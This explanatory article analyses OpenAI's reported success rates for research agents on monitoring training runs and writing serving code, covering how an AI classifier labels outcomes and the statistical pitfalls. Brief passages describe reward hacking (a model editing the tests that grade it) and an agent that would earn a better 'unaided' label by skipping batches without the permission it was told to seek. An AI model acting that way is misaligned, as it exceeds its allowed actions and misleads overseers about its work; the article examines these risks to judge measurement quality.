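# How well AI agents do AI research work: OpenAI's November 2026 figures on training-run monitoring and serving code

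## What OpenAI reported and what the headline figures mean

A coding agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading files and writing code. OpenAI gives such agents to its own researchers, and on 18 November 2026 it published an account of how the agents perform, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI estimated that agents completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems without human intervention, and 25% of tasks writing code for model inference and serving. Both estimates cover 1 August to 18 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

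A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the model fits data or earns reward. This takes hours to months on many chips. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question. Serving means doing this for many users at once, quickly and cheaply. The 79% figure is about looking after a model while it trains, and the 25% figure is about the software that runs it.

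Much of the coverage led with a different figure. The headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) refers to tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed 23% of those without help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These percentages are for tasks grouped by length, while the 79% and 25% are for tasks grouped by kind of work, and the two sets cannot be combined. The figures by length compare March with October, but the 79% and 25% cover a single eleven-week period, so they cannot show whether agents are getting better at either job.

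"Jagged", in OpenAI's title, is a technical term. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use it for models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's example fits only loosely, since hardly anyone finds serving code simple. But performance is still uneven, so an agent's record on one skilled task is a poor guide to its record on another.

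### Reading the two percentages

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, gives a catchier version of the finding. The rest of its headline says that agents stumble on "core software engineering", and its summary line says that they fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Each of these three claims is wrong in some respect.

The 79% figure for checks is a share of the tasks researchers delegated to agents, not a score on a fixed list of questions. OpenAI estimated after each task whether the agent had completed it without a person correcting or redirecting it. (In OpenAI's earlier work on the subject, the estimate came from another AI system that classified the outcomes.) One monitoring task can contain many checks. If a researcher asks an agent to watch a run overnight, and the agent looks at the loss, a running measure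 of the model's error, every ten minutes until morning, the whole night counts as one task.

The 79% figure also does not mean that agents catch 79% of the faults that arise in training. If nothing goes wrong in a run overnight, an agent can complete its task without finding any faults. In another run, five things may go wrong and the agent may spot four of them. The share of faults that agents catch is a different measurement, which requires knowing how many faults there were.

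"Core software engineering" is much too broad a label for the 25% figure, which covers only code for inference and serving. Researchers have agents write plenty of other code. In its first report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest type in January and had grown by August. A low rate for serving code is weak evidence about the rest of that work. There is also anecdotal evidence against the headline, since OpenAI's staff told the company that agents excel at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure, which most people would count as software engineering.

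"Fail 75%" is the most misleading of the three, because it treats every task outside the 25% as a failure. A delegated task can end in at least three ways. The agent completes it alone, or the agent completes it after a person has stepped in, or the task does not get done. The unaided success rate is

unaided success rate = tasks completed without intervention ÷ all tasks counted

and only the first kind of ending goes into the top of the fraction. Out of 100 serving-code tasks, then, agents finish 25 alone. The other 75 are a mixture of tasks that agents finished with help and tasks that nobody would call finished, and the unaided rate alone cannot settle how many there are of each.

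The number of tasks finished with help may be large. In September OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one intervention. If the same were true of serving code, there would be more than 25 aided successes in addition to the 25 unaided ones, and agents would have completed over half of the 100 tasks with or without help. The September figure covers all kinds of work in one time band over an earlier period, so 50% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for serving code, but it gives an idea of how wrong "fail 75%" could be. Similarly, the 21% of monitoring tasks outside the 79% shouldn't all be assumed to be failures.

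Despite these objections, the 25% matters a good deal to researchers, because it measures how often they can hand over a task without having to step in. But it doesn't distinguish degrees of help. A serving-code task that needed one sentence of correction and one for which an engineer had to rewrite half the program both fall outside the 25%.

The page title of Udinmwen's article, however, correctly describes agents as finishing 46% of multi-hour research tasks "without human help", which is what OpenAI was estimating.

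### Where the two jobs sit in the making of a model

The agents that OpenAI's researchers use can take many actions before replying to a request, whereas a chatbot just writes an answer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic tools as systems to which a user can delegate a task of many steps, and which inspect files, run commands, use other software, and create or change documents and code along the way. An agent asked to find out why an experiment crashed might open the log, trace the error to a line of code, change the line, restart the experiment and report back. OpenAI's own agentic tool is Codex, which it released in April 2025 for software development. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, found that its use within the company was nearly universal.

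According to OpenAI's September account, much of its researchers' work aims to get new improvements into its main models. Someone has to think of an improvement, which might be a better mix of training data or a change to how the model learns. Someone also has to write evaluations, which test whether a model has got better, and build the infrastructure for trying the idea at scale. During training, people or agents have to catch bugs and unsafe or misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what the developers intend. The ideas that work then go into a core training run, the large, expensive run that produces the model. OpenAI added that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

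Models are trained in stages. Leading companies keep most of their recipes private, but the *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes how a smaller model was trained. Its developers started with GLM-4.5-Air, a base model that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and then large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

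Monitoring comes in the middle of this chain, while a run is under way. The loss may jump, a machine may stall, or a batch of bad data may get in. An unnoticed fault can waste days of computing time on a great many chips, so someone has to keep watch, even at night and on weekends. OpenAI's researchers increasingly give this job to agents. In the company's September breakdown, monitoring runs was one of the two kinds of agent work that stood out for their growth between January and August.

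Serving is the last stage, when a model has passed its evaluations and goes out to users. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's piece about its own Jalapeño chip, describes the aim of improving throughput, latency, energy efficiency and cost together. Throughput is how much output the system produces in total, and latency is how long a user waits for it. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, handling many requests in one batch makes better use of a chip but may keep each user waiting longer. OpenAI also notes that training and high-volume inference place different demands on chips, software and networks. Code that has to meet several such targets at once gives an agent more ways to fall short, which may partly explain why it needs help so often.

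Research also depends on inference code, even though inference comes at the end of the chain. In reinforcement learning, the model has to run inference to produce attempts before they can be scored. The developers of INTELLECT-3 list support for inference among the main features of their training software. Evaluations also need inference, because the model has to answer the test questions. In its September report, OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean every member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A "research task" in these statistics can therefore be engineering work that a reader would not think of as research.

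For its September report, OpenAI sorted agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Training runs and serving both come under "run", and writing code comes under "build". Neither headline job has much to do with "decide", the phase in which people choose what to work on and what to drop. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. An agent could score 100% on both jobs and still be unable to tell a good research idea from a bad one.

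### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI collected these figures partly because of a goal it announced in the autumn of 2025, which was to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In the report of 6 September, it said it had met that goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

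That definition is easier to meet than the job title might suggest. An intern who works under direction may need correcting often, so a 25% unaided rate on serving code does not contradict the claim. The part about "a few days" is harder to reconcile with the published rates. In October, agents completed without help about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a task of a few days is several times longer. An agent might still finish one with enough steering, since the definition allows steering but leaves the amount open. OpenAI also took the measurements itself, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

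OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and would need less human input or supervision when it runs experiments. OpenAI says the researcher would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Under either description, the large change from intern to researcher is who chooses the research questions. For now, OpenAI says, people still choose them, judge which findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

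Both goals are based on the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term writers use in a weaker and a stronger sense. EconoTimes defines it as AI helping to speed the development of later AI systems. Kahn defines it as AI models designing and building the next generation with little human intervention. Agents that brought the next model forward by a week by saving researchers time on debugging would be a small step of RSI in the weaker sense, but would fall far short of the stronger one. OpenAI calls the far end of this process "full RSI" and wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

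This is also OpenAI's stated reason for publishing. It believes the law should require AI companies, including itself, to track their progress toward RSI publicly, and in November it again proposed that they publish indicators of that progress. Its November report groups such indicators under three headings. Inputs include how much researchers use agents and what that use costs relative to human labor. Process covers research activity and the researchers' own views. Outputs range from lines of code changed to an index of what the company's models can do.

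Some of these metrics, especially lines of code, are easy to count but hard to interpret. Success rates come closer to showing whether the research is getting done, but a person or system has to decide whether each task succeeded. In September, OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary and warned that metrics of this sort are complex to develop and validate.

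## How success rates were estimated from agents' work records

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, decide whether each task had succeeded. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which only labels the text it is given, an agentic classifier can look for evidence of what happened before choosing a label. Asking its researchers how each task went would have interrupted them many times a day.

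### From a session to a label

The classifier works from the record of an agent's session, which can include the researcher's request, the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and anything else the researcher typed. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an evaluation takes twice as long as it did last week. The agent first checks the wrong machines. The researcher points this out, and an hour later the agent finds and corrects a faulty setting. The next evaluation runs at its old speed.

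To include this session in its statistics, OpenAI needs to know what kind of work it was, how long a person would have needed, whether it succeeded and whether anyone intervened. The session was troubleshooting that might have taken a person three hours. It succeeded only after someone intervened, so it counts as a success but not an unaided one.

OpenAI took its list of kinds of work from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks, which economists use to estimate which jobs AI might affect. It is too coarse for AI research because one of its tasks for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI therefore broke its six phases of AI research down into more than sixty tasks, and suggested that someone could use the list to classify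 AI companies' internal usage logs. It published the list in June, and by September OpenAI had applied it to its own logs.

The boundaries between the categories affect the success rates. Epoch AI's category for monitoring runs includes watching a run, catching problems and fixing them. Fixing a run is usually harder than noticing that it has broken. If researchers often start a new session for the repair, and the classifier labels that session as coding, then the monitoring category is left with the easier part of the job and its success rate goes up.

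Serving code has a similar problem. An agent that rewrites part of the serving software to stop it crashing is writing code, which Epoch AI puts under the "build" phase, but it is also keeping the service reliable, which goes under "run". Epoch AI calls its scheme a first attempt and lists reducing the overlap between categories as a next step. It also tried to split up any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times. "Writing code for model inference and serving" looks like a candidate for splitting, because it could include both changing one line in a settings file and redesigning how a model is spread over hundreds of chips. The 25% would then be an average over the two.

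In September, OpenAI used the scheme to sort tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Long sessions count for more than short ones in that breakdown, whereas a success rate is based on outcomes. A kind of work can therefore account for a large share of the tokens but few of the tasks.

OpenAI uses the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. Johnston and colleagues similarly measured the size of requests to Codex by the hours an experienced human would take. Human time is a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI. Renaming a variable in 500 files by hand might take a person all day and an agent a few minutes. Hindsight may also distort the estimates. An estimator that has seen an agent solve a problem in ten minutes may rate the problem as smaller than it looked at the start. Successes would then tend to be placed in shorter time bands and failures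 in longer ones, making the success rate appear to fall more steeply with task length than it does.

To judge outcomes, OpenAI counted only tasks with a "ground truth", meaning evidence of what actually happened. The agent's own closing message is weak evidence, since an agent can be wrong about whether it succeeded. Better evidence might be that a piece of code passed its tests and colleagues accepted it, or that a crashed experiment ran to the end after a restart.

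Interventions are hard to label. A researcher who writes "Use the larger dataset instead" might be correcting the agent's mistake or might have had a change of mind. If the classifier counts a change of mind as an intervention, the unaided rate comes out too low. A researcher may also fix the agent's code by hand in another window, which leaves no trace in the session and makes the rate too high.

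Epoch AI rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, which distinguishes degrees of help. At level 4, the AI does most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises and corrects it. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement. An agent at level 4 is very useful, but if a person has to correct it once in every task, its unaided success rate is zero.

In its September results, OpenAI excluded every task whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users.

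For the November report, OpenAI used an updated methodology to compare March with October, according to EconoTimes. The September success rates included tasks in which a person had intervened, while the November rates cover only tasks that agents completed without intervention. It would therefore be a mistake to read the September and November figures as a single trend.

### The results for longer and shorter tasks

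The November figures by length are as follows.

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 23 points |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 22 points |

The success rates for the two bands rose by almost the same number of percentage points, but the rate for longer tasks nearly tripled while the rate for shorter tasks doubled. Both comparisons are valid, so a claim that agents are improving fastest on long tasks depends on measuring improvement as a ratio. A less ambiguous finding is that agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

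These rates exclude tasks that agents finished with help. In the months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks completed unaided would be less than half of all successes, and agents would have completed more than 70% in total. The share of successes that needed help may well have fallen since the summer, in which case the total would be lower.

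Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the headline rates for monitoring and serving code. If each rate came from only 50 independent tasks, the smallest number of sessions that OpenAI allowed for a point on its September chart, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points. The actual difference is 54 points. Chance is harder to rule out for the rise in each time band, because on the same assumption a rise of 23 points would have a margin of about 18. With several hundred tasks in each month, chance would be an unlikely explanation for those rises too.

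Because of the 50-user minimum, a specialized job that only 30 people at OpenAI do can't have its own point on such a chart, however many sessions they run. Long tasks may also be missing from the early months, when few researchers delegated them.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

A success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose that researchers delegate a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and that agents always complete 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy in March, the overall rate is

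0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%

By October the researchers have learned what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate are easy. The overall rate is now

0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%

These invented numbers exactly reproduce the published rise in the two-to-four-hour band, even though the agents are no better than before. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

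According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself warned against reading the increase purely as a gain in the agents' ability, because researchers may now be handing over different tasks. The Rundown AI likewise wrote that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

There is some evidence that the mix of tasks did change. In September, OpenAI reported a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. If ten tasks in every hundred switched from serving code (published success rate 25%) to monitoring (79%), the overall rate would rise by about five points. For the whole rise of 23 points, 43 tasks in every hundred would have to switch. Growth in monitoring could therefore explain some of the rise, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

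OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks. Sorting by length accounts for the longer tasks, but if the work within each band became more demanding, the published rise would understate how much the agents improved. The overall rate can even stay flat while agents improve. In the invented example, agents might complete 75% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones by the following spring. If researchers respond by handing over harder work, so that only 42% of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is still 46%, although the agents have become much better at both kinds of task.

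The published figures do not show how much each of these effects contributed. At least some of the rise probably came from better agents, because the rate went up by more than 20 points in both time bands. The mix of work could explain the whole rise only if researchers had shifted very heavily toward easier work in both.

The standard correction for this problem is to hold the mix of tasks fixed. Statisticians would calculate October's success rate separately for each kind of task, then average those rates using March's proportions. In the invented example, this would give 23% for both months, showing that the agents had not improved. However, the correction accounts only for differences between the categories. If researchers learn to give agents the easier monitoring tasks and keep the difficult ones for themselves, the success rate on monitoring will rise, and the correction won't remove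 that increase.

### Mistakes by the classifier

The classifier will sometimes be wrong, and two quantities describe how often. Its sensitivity is the share of real unaided successes that it labels as unaided successes. Its specificity is the share of all other tasks that it correctly labels as something else. If the true unaided success rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

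The first part of the sum is the real successes that the classifier labels correctly, and the second part is the other tasks that it wrongly labels as successes. If, for illustration, sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the published rates would correspond to the following true rates.

| Tasks | Published rate | True rate if sensitivity and specificity are both 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 86% |
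| Inference and serving code | 25% | 19% |
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 16% |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 45% |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% | 4% |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 31% |

Errors of this kind pull every rate toward the middle, so the real gap between monitoring and serving code would be wider than the published 68 points, and the real improvement between March and October would also be larger than published.

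Low success rates are especially sensitive to false successes. If specificity were 87%, the classifier would wrongly pass 13% of the tasks that were not unaided successes, so it would report a 13% success rate even if agents had never completed a task alone. Estimating the March rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks therefore requires a more accurate classifier than estimating the October rate.

The calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on every kind of work, which may not be true. Judging whether an agent watched a run properly differs from judging whether its code works. If the classifier often passed bad monitoring work (95% sensitivity, 60% specificity) and often rejected good serving code (70% sensitivity, 98% specificity), the true success rates would be about 71% for monitoring and 34% for serving code, and the gap would shrink from 54 points to 37.

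The order of the two jobs is much more reliable than the exact percentages, because only a very bad classifier could have produced the gap if the true rates were equal. If both were 50%, the classifier would have needed errors such as passing 60% of the other monitoring tasks while recognizing nearly all the real monitoring successes, and rejecting more than half of the serving code that agents had successfully written alone. Anyone who checks a few dozen sessions by hand should notice errors that large.

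Unaided success is harder to label than success alone, because the classifier has to be right about both the outcome and whether there was an intervention. If it correctly identifies 90% of successes and 90% of cases without an intervention, and the two kinds of error are independent, it will identify only 81% of unaided successes.

OpenAI's September report explains which tasks and chart points it excluded, but gives no accuracy figures for the classifier. Researchers could check its accuracy by labeling a random sample of their own sessions and comparing their labels with the classifier's, separately for each kind of work.

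### Tasks with no clear outcome

Leaving out uncertain cases sounds cautious, but it can bias a success rate in either direction. Suppose that the classifier could not determine the outcome of 30% of monitoring tasks, and that OpenAI excluded them as it did in September. The 79% would then describe only the remaining 70% of tasks. If every excluded task was a failure, the true rate would be

0.70 × 79% = 55%

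If every excluded task was an unaided success, it would be

0.70 × 79% + 30% = 85%

The 30% is an invented figure. If OpenAI had excluded the same share of serving-code tasks, the true rate for serving code could be anywhere from about 18% to 48%, which still does not overlap with the range for monitoring. The ranges would begin to overlap only if OpenAI had excluded about 35% of the tasks of each kind. At that point, the two true rates would be equal only if all the excluded monitoring tasks were failures and all the excluded serving tasks were successes.

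The excluded tasks are unlikely to be that one-sided. Some are probably failures that nobody recorded, since a researcher who loses patience with an agent may close the session and do the work by hand. Others are probably successes, since a researcher who gets a good answer may simply move on. In both cases, the record has no clear ending.

Monitoring may produce more of these uncertain cases than coding does. Coding usually leaves something to check, such as a test result or a change that a colleague accepted. But if an agent watches a run all night and reports that nothing went wrong, confirming that report takes other evidence. A normal finish would be some evidence, although small faults can go unnoticed for a long time. The 79% for monitoring may therefore depend more on how OpenAI handled uncertain outcomes than the 25% for serving code does.

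### Comparison with benchmarks

These estimates can go wrong in many ways, and a benchmark has some advantages over them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Every model gets the same tasks, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot affect the result, and outsiders can often repeat the test.

But benchmark scores have been a poor guide to how AI performs at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Benchmark developers often aim to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for the test. The best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete, but Epoch AI adds that the tasks used for it leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines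 of code with no clear criterion of success. The problem may be growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

One response is to build tests out of real work. Hong and colleagues took tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held models to the standards they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That score can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because Hong and colleagues measured how much of a rubric a model completed, so it could get credit for part of a task, while OpenAI's unaided rate gives no partial credit.

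Work records provide more information than benchmarks because they cover tasks that researchers actually needed done, in the company's own code. They can also show how often people had to step in, which a benchmark can't measure if it runs the agent alone. And because researchers choose what to delegate, the records reflect how much they trust the agents. If serving engineers stopped giving agents a certain kind of job, the decline would appear in the records but not in benchmark results.

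Like benchmarks, OpenAI's method favors work that is easy to grade, because it counts only tasks with a ground-truth outcome. A vague request such as "see whether this idea is worth pursuing" may have no clear outcome for months, if ever. Handling such requests is a large part of what separates a researcher from an intern, yet they are among the most likely to be left out of the statistics.

Neither an unaided success rate nor a benchmark score measures how much time agents save. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an earlier Epoch AI study, five participants preferred measuring the productivity gains of researchers who use AI tools to testing agents on their own. For serving code, the two approaches could give considerably different results. Suppose an engineer delegates four tasks that would each take three hours. The agent completes one alone, which matches the 25%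 rate and saves three hours. It completes each of the other three with an hour of the engineer's help, saving six more hours. Two thirds of the time saved would come from tasks that don't count toward the unaided success rate. If the engineer instead had to spend four hours on each of those three tasks untangling the agent's code, delegating the four tasks would save no time overall, but the unaided success rate would still be 25%.

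## Why monitoring and serving code may differ so much

Labeling errors alone are unlikely to have produced a gap of 54 percentage points, so most of it probably comes from differences in the work or in what counts as finishing it. Monitoring is mostly reading signals and choosing from a short list of responses. An agent that writes serving code has to change a program that many people depend on, and a mistake may not show up for days.

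### How people and agents watch a training run

At each step of a training run, the software feeds the model a batch of data, calculates the loss, and computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch. A large run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, and the software logs measurements throughout.

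| Signal | What it measures | Possible sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's error on the current batch | A sudden jump, or a slow rise over hours |
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient | A jump, often close to a jump in the loss |
| Throughput | Tokens processed per second | A drop, perhaps because one machine is slow |
| Hardware errors | Faults in processors, memory and network | Repeated errors on the same machine |
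| Reward | The model's score in reinforcement learning | A rise without better evaluation results |
| Evaluation scores | Performance on separate tests | A fall while the loss keeps improving |

Most of these signs can also be harmless. The loss may jump because one batch was unusually hard, then come back down a few steps later. But an apparent improvement can signal a fault. If a model's reward for solving programming problems suddenly climbs, the model may have learned to program better, or it may have learned to edit the tests that check its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Someone has to read a sample of the model's attempts to find out which.

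Diagnosing a problem usually means narrowing down the possible causes. Suppose throughput falls by 30%. The chips in a large run exchange results at every step, so they all run at the speed of the slowest one. If one machine is taking longer than the rest, that machine is probably faulty. If they have all slowed down equally, the storage system, the network or a recent code change is a more likely cause.

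The usual responses are to alert a person, replace a machine, skip some data, or restart from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Restarting loses any training done since the last checkpoint. If the software saves one every hour, a crash loses half an hour of training on average, plus the time it takes to restart.

Meta published fault counts for an earlier large run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. In one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, the GPUs' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Silent data corruption, in which a chip gets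 a calculation wrong without any error appearing in the logs, caused six.

Despite all this, Meta's staff had to do significant work by hand only three times, and the run spent more than 90% of its time training. Ordinary automation handled the other stops. An agent that restarts crashed runs is therefore doing what scripts could already do in 2024. Agents can add more when a run keeps going but looks wrong.

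In such cases even experts can misread the cause. When Google trained its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, the loss spiked about 20 times. *PaLM* (2022) reports that engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. The spikes came from the combination of particular batches and a particular model state. The fix alone suggested bad data, but when the engineers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike.

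### A night of monitoring, from request to outcome

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to watch a training run on 512 GPUs until eight in the morning. The agent may restart the run if a machine fails, but it has to wake the researcher before changing the data or the settings.

At 11:40 p.m. throughput drops by 30%. The agent compares the machines, finds a slow one with a growing number of memory errors, replaces it with a spare, and restarts from the 11:00 checkpoint. At 3:10 a.m. the loss jumps and the gradient norm rises to 20 times its usual value. The agent waits 50 steps to see whether the loss recovers. It doesn't, so the agent pauses the run and wakes the researcher, who agrees to roll back and skip 300 batches. By morning the loss is back on its earlier path.

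This session should count as a success, because the agent noticed both faults, responded sensibly, and kept to its instructions. A classifier could reasonably label it as aided or unaided, since the researcher had to make a decision at 3 a.m. but had asked to be woken, and didn't correct or redirect the agent.

The agent might have received a better label if it had broken its instructions and skipped the 300 batches without asking. The run would still have recovered, and the record would show no human involvement after the first request. If the classifier based its label mainly on whether the run recovered, it would count this as an unaided success.

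### How inference and serving code works

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates, and decode speed mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory. Code that speeds up one phase may therefore not speed up the other.

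Batching makes decode more efficient. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, but if they generate one token for each of 32 users at once, all 32 can share much of that reading. The resulting trade-off between throughput and latency can be large. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, the existing hardware used for comparison processed 44,960 tokens per second per kilowatt at its most efficient setting, but only 427 at the setting that gave each user the fastest response.

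Batching also uses up memory. While generating an answer, the system keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. In a standard design, its size for each token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the system stores a "key" and a "value", the two sets of numbers that the model uses to look back at earlier text. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about half a megabyte, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 52 gigabytes. The GPUs that Meta trained it on have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving code has to decide which conversations to keep in memory, which to move elsewhere, and what to do when there isn't room for a new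 one.

The model itself takes up even more space. Its 405 billion parameters need 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so engineers have to split the model across at least 11 such GPUs. They can put different layers on different GPUs or divide each layer among several. Either way, the GPUs have to exchange results, and some may sit idle until data arrive.

Engineers write custom kernels to get more speed out of each chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, in a way that suits the hardware. OpenAI says that every new family of models still needs new kernels and its own optimizations on Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, says that larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip. This is awkward for OpenAI, which most needs to serve its newest models.

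Finally, fast code has to produce the right numbers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A different kernel or batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so change the model's output slightly.

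For someone chatting with a model, such differences rarely matter. They matter much more in reinforcement learning, where inference code produces the model's attempts and training code then recalculates how likely the model was to write each token. The two programs should agree. Suppose that the logarithms of their probabilities differ by random errors with a typical size of 0.01 per token. Over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, the errors add up to about

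√10,000 × 0.01 = 1

so the programs typically disagree about the probability of the whole attempt by a factor of about 2.7. If the training method doesn't correct for this, the model learns from attempts that it would not quite have made, and training can become unstable.

### How a change can pass its tests and still fail

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make reinforcement learning faster. The model being trained makes many attempts at each problem, and every attempt begins with the same text, so the agent writes code that stores the KV cache for that text and reuses it. The new code passes all its tests, its outputs match those of the old code, and it runs 30% faster in a trial.

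In a real run, however, the training code updates the model's parameters every few minutes. The cached results come from the old parameters, so new attempts mix calculations from two versions of the model. Nothing crashes, but the reward rises a little more slowly than it should. The tests could not have revealed the problem because they used one fixed model. The fix is a single line that clears the cache after each update, but someone might need several days to discover that it is missing.

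To succeed, the agent's change had to meet at least six requirements: run faster, give the same outputs, stay within the memory limit, work after the parameters change, keep working if a machine fails, and be clear enough for colleagues to maintain. The researcher mentioned only speed in the request.

If a colleague notices the missing line during code review, the agent can add it, and the task counts as a success with an intervention. If nobody notices, the record may look better, with passing tests, an accepted change and no correction. Tests may also miss problems with formatting and general code quality. This is partly why METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, warned that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do on real work.

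Experienced engineers make this kind of mistake too. Anthropic described one in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Its engineers rewrote the code that picks each token of an answer and removed an old workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The system then sometimes misidentified the most likely tokens, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality that users reported.

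### Is serving code just longer work?

Of the possible explanations for the gap, a difference in difficulty has the most support in OpenAI's own statements. In September OpenAI wrote that agents need significant steering, "especially as task complexity rises", and it measured difficulty by the time a person would need. If serving tasks would take a person much longer than monitoring tasks, agents should succeed at them less often.

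The October figures allow a rough test of whether task length explains the gap. The unaided rate was 11 points lower for four-to-eight-hour tasks than for tasks half as long. If every doubling of length lowered the rate by 11 points, a gap of 54 points would require about five doublings, so serving tasks would have to be about 30 times as long as monitoring tasks. The average monitoring task would then take a person around 20 minutes, and the average serving task more than 11 hours.

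Twenty minutes is believable for a monitoring task, but an average of 11 hours for serving code seems too long, because engineers presumably also delegate many small changes. Differences in task length may well explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The length of a monitoring task is also hard to define. Watching a run overnight might take ten hours, but a person might spend only half an hour looking at charts. If OpenAI's classifier counted all the elapsed time, many monitoring tasks would be in the longest bands, and their 79% success rate would be evidence against task length as an explanation for the difference between monitoring and serving code.

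### Checking, private knowledge and many requirements

The other explanations are inferences from how the two kinds of work are done. One is that agents do better when they can check their own work quickly and with few resources. After restarting a run, an agent can see within minutes whether the loss is falling again. It can also run small tests of serving code within minutes, but a realistic test may need dozens of scarce chips and a copy of real traffic.

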